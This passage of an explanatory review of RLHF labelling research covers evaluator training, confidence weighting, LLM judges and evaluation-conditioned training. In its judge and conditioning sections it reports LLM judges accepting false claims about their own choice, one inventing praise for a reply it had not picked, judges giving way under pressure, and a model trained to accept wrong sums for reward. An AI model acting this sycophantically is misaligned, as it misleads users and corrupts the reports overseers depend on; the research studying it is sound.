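|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then test in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score had a large effect, but a real developer couldn't do it because they would already need to know the evaluators' values. Teaching also worked well, except when people had to apply the harder rule about decisions to a new game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort and moved people about 10 points towards the rule about points scored, but not towards the rule about decisions. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the test of displayed scores.

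The effect of wording is also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question significantly shifted people towards judging decisions.

The rules largely coincide for a single chatbot reply, because the reply is one step and not a sequence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks. They also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label, some judging outcomes and others judging decisions. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket was a bad decision. An algorithm could learn from both kinds if each label were marked with the question the person was answering.

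Evaluators' choices may also depend on what they think the model can do, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025). Someone watching a car squeeze through a narrow gap might approve if she thinks the driver is skilled, and object if she thinks the driver was lucky. In a study that used driving videos, priming people with different beliefs about the driver had a small effect on their preferences. An evaluator who overestimates a coding assistant might likewise reward an ambitious plan that it can't carry out, so developers may want to tell evaluators what the current model can and can't do.

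### Better labels or just a better fit

Teaching people to follow a rule makes their labels easier to learn from, but it could also hide the rule's errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have some evidence on this from a questionnaire they used mainly to investigate tiredness. After the test in a different game, people rated how often they had agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.8 for the rule about points scored and 6.6 for the rule about decisions, yet people's choices matched the points rule 86% of the time and the decisions rule only 73%.

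The group that agreed less with its rule followed it more closely. People followed the decisions rule less well because it was harder to apply. But people also seem to have followed the points rule more closely partly because they set their own opinions aside.

Labels that fit the formula better don't guarantee a better model. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the points rule and tested them in the same game, the labels fitted the formula much better, but the vehicle often played badly with the values the algorithm learned from those labels. The researchers traced this partly to a shortage of clips in which the vehicle reached the goal. The vehicle did play better when they taught people the same rule and then collected labels in the new game.

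The researchers could find this out only because they had set the true values themselves, and nobody has a list of true values for chatbot replies. Suppose an evaluator marks down a correct reply because it's condescending, and her training then teaches her to consider only accuracy and completeness. Her labels will agree better with her colleagues', and a reward model will predict them more accurately, but the developer will have lost its only sign that the reply was condescending.

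One way to check the effect of evaluator training would be to collect labels from trained and untrained evaluators, train a model on each set, and have people who never learned the rule taught to the trained evaluators compare the two models. If these people prefer the model built from the trained evaluators' labels, the evaluator training removed mistakes, but if they prefer the other model, it removed something they cared about.

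### Confidence, discussion and time

Weighting labels by the evaluator's confidence has been only partly tested on preference data. Anthropic's early project dropped the weakest preferences, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeat their strong preferences more reliably than their slight ones. Weighting should therefore reduce random error, but it could easily make a bias worse. Suppose 40% of evaluators choose a wrong reply because of its authoritative tone, and they are twice as confident as the 60% who choose the right one. If each label counts in proportion to confidence, the wrong reply wins with 57% of the total weight.

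In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers became surer of wrong answers as they researched them, which suggests this worry is plausible. Wu recommends calibrating people's confidence, so that those who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time, but did not test whether this improves labels.

The evidence for discussion does come from preference data, since the researchers in OpenAI's summarization project agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed. But higher agreement does not show that their judgments were more accurate, because one persuasive colleague could have swayed the others. Wu suggests a related procedure, also untested, in which evaluators must state their criteria before they choose.

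Giving evaluators more time is the most obvious remedy, but nobody seems to have tested it on preference labels. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers did not outperform the model they were checking, even after long research. More time probably helps most when evaluators know enough to find the answer but a deadline stops them.

### AI help for evaluators

An AI assistant can look for errors that the evaluator would miss, but how much this improves her labels depends on whether she can check its output. Suppose she finds 30% of factual errors alone, and an assistant independently flags 80% of them, citing the faulty sentence and a source for each. If she can confirm every real error it flags, she will catch 86% of the errors (1 − 0.7 × 0.2), and she can dismiss the false alarms. If she can't follow the source, she has to decide whether to trust the assistant, and her label may simply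 repeat its output.

Recchia and colleagues tested two aids, lists of checking questions and arguments for both answers, and neither clearly made people more accurate. But the models that wrote them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old. A stronger assistant would presumably find more errors, but people would also have better reason to defer to it, so its remaining mistakes might be harder to catch.

Human judgement should be most reliable where the evaluator knows something the assistant doesn't, such as what she meant by her question or whether a reply hurt her feelings.

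### Language models as judges

A language model that replaces the evaluator doesn't get tired or lose money by reading carefully. But it still has to fill any gaps in the instructions, and it has biases, including the preferences for longer replies and for whichever reply comes first that were seen in *PRIMEAPE*. The effect of order is easy to remove by asking twice with the replies swapped, as the bias detector in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* did. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for length, which affects every label when one model does all the judging, whereas people in a large group might disagree about length.

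Wu tested how firmly LLM judges stick to their choices. Fifteen models from eight providers each chose between two replies for 200 pairs from Anthropic's data and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

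In one conversation from a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 picked reply B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps. When told that it had picked A, it accepted this, praised A for being focused and dismissed B as a "confusing tangent".

In a separate condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but pressed the model to change it. The median model gave way 91.4% of the time, excluding two models because of a flaw in the procedure. Most of these judges could evidently identify their choice but would abandon it under pressure.

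Wu also repeated the calm test with models that had stated their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been checking the claim against its own written reasons. The paper's abstract presents this as the general pattern, but only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, and six detected nearly every false statement with or without written reasons.

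For ordinary preference labelling, it may not matter much if a judge gives way under pressure, because a developer usually asks for one verdict and doesn't argue with it. It matters more when the judge takes part in a conversation, such as when a developer asks it to reconsider or two AI systems debate in front of it. All fifteen models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may give way less often. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak, so close pairs are a problem for LLM judges as well as for people.

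### Telling the model who is judging

If a developer can't get unbiased labels, it can tell the model how its evaluator is biased. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator instead, hoping the model has learned how its answers should change with the description.

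They tested this on sycophancy with simple addition problems. A model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. With a very suggestible evaluator, the model earned more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting it. The prompt stated the level of suggestibility, and in the final test it stated a level of zero, which the model had never seen in training.

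A second experiment trained a model with 8 billion parameters on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. Each training prompt named the slant, and the prompt in the final test said "UNBIASED". Both experiments included a control that shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the feedback.

| Measure | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before training |
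|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted the user's sum | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Treated both political sides evenly | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |

Shuffled descriptions didn't help, so the models must have used what the descriptions said. In the addition experiment, though, the model learned to respond strongly to the description in only six of nine training runs, and stayed sycophantic in the other three. In the political experiment, the method undid less than half of the damage done by the slanted training data, and the original model was still the most even-handed.

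The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the political answers, and a related model had written the training text. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader may have given higher scores to answers in a familiar style. This could distort the comparison with the original model, but it is less likely to explain the differences between the three trained versions, because they all learned from the same text.

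The developer also has to describe the evaluators accurately. Harris and colleagues could do this because they had invented their evaluators. To describe a real evaluator as 80% suggestible, a developer would first have to separate her bias from her values, and her choices alone don't contain enough information to do that.
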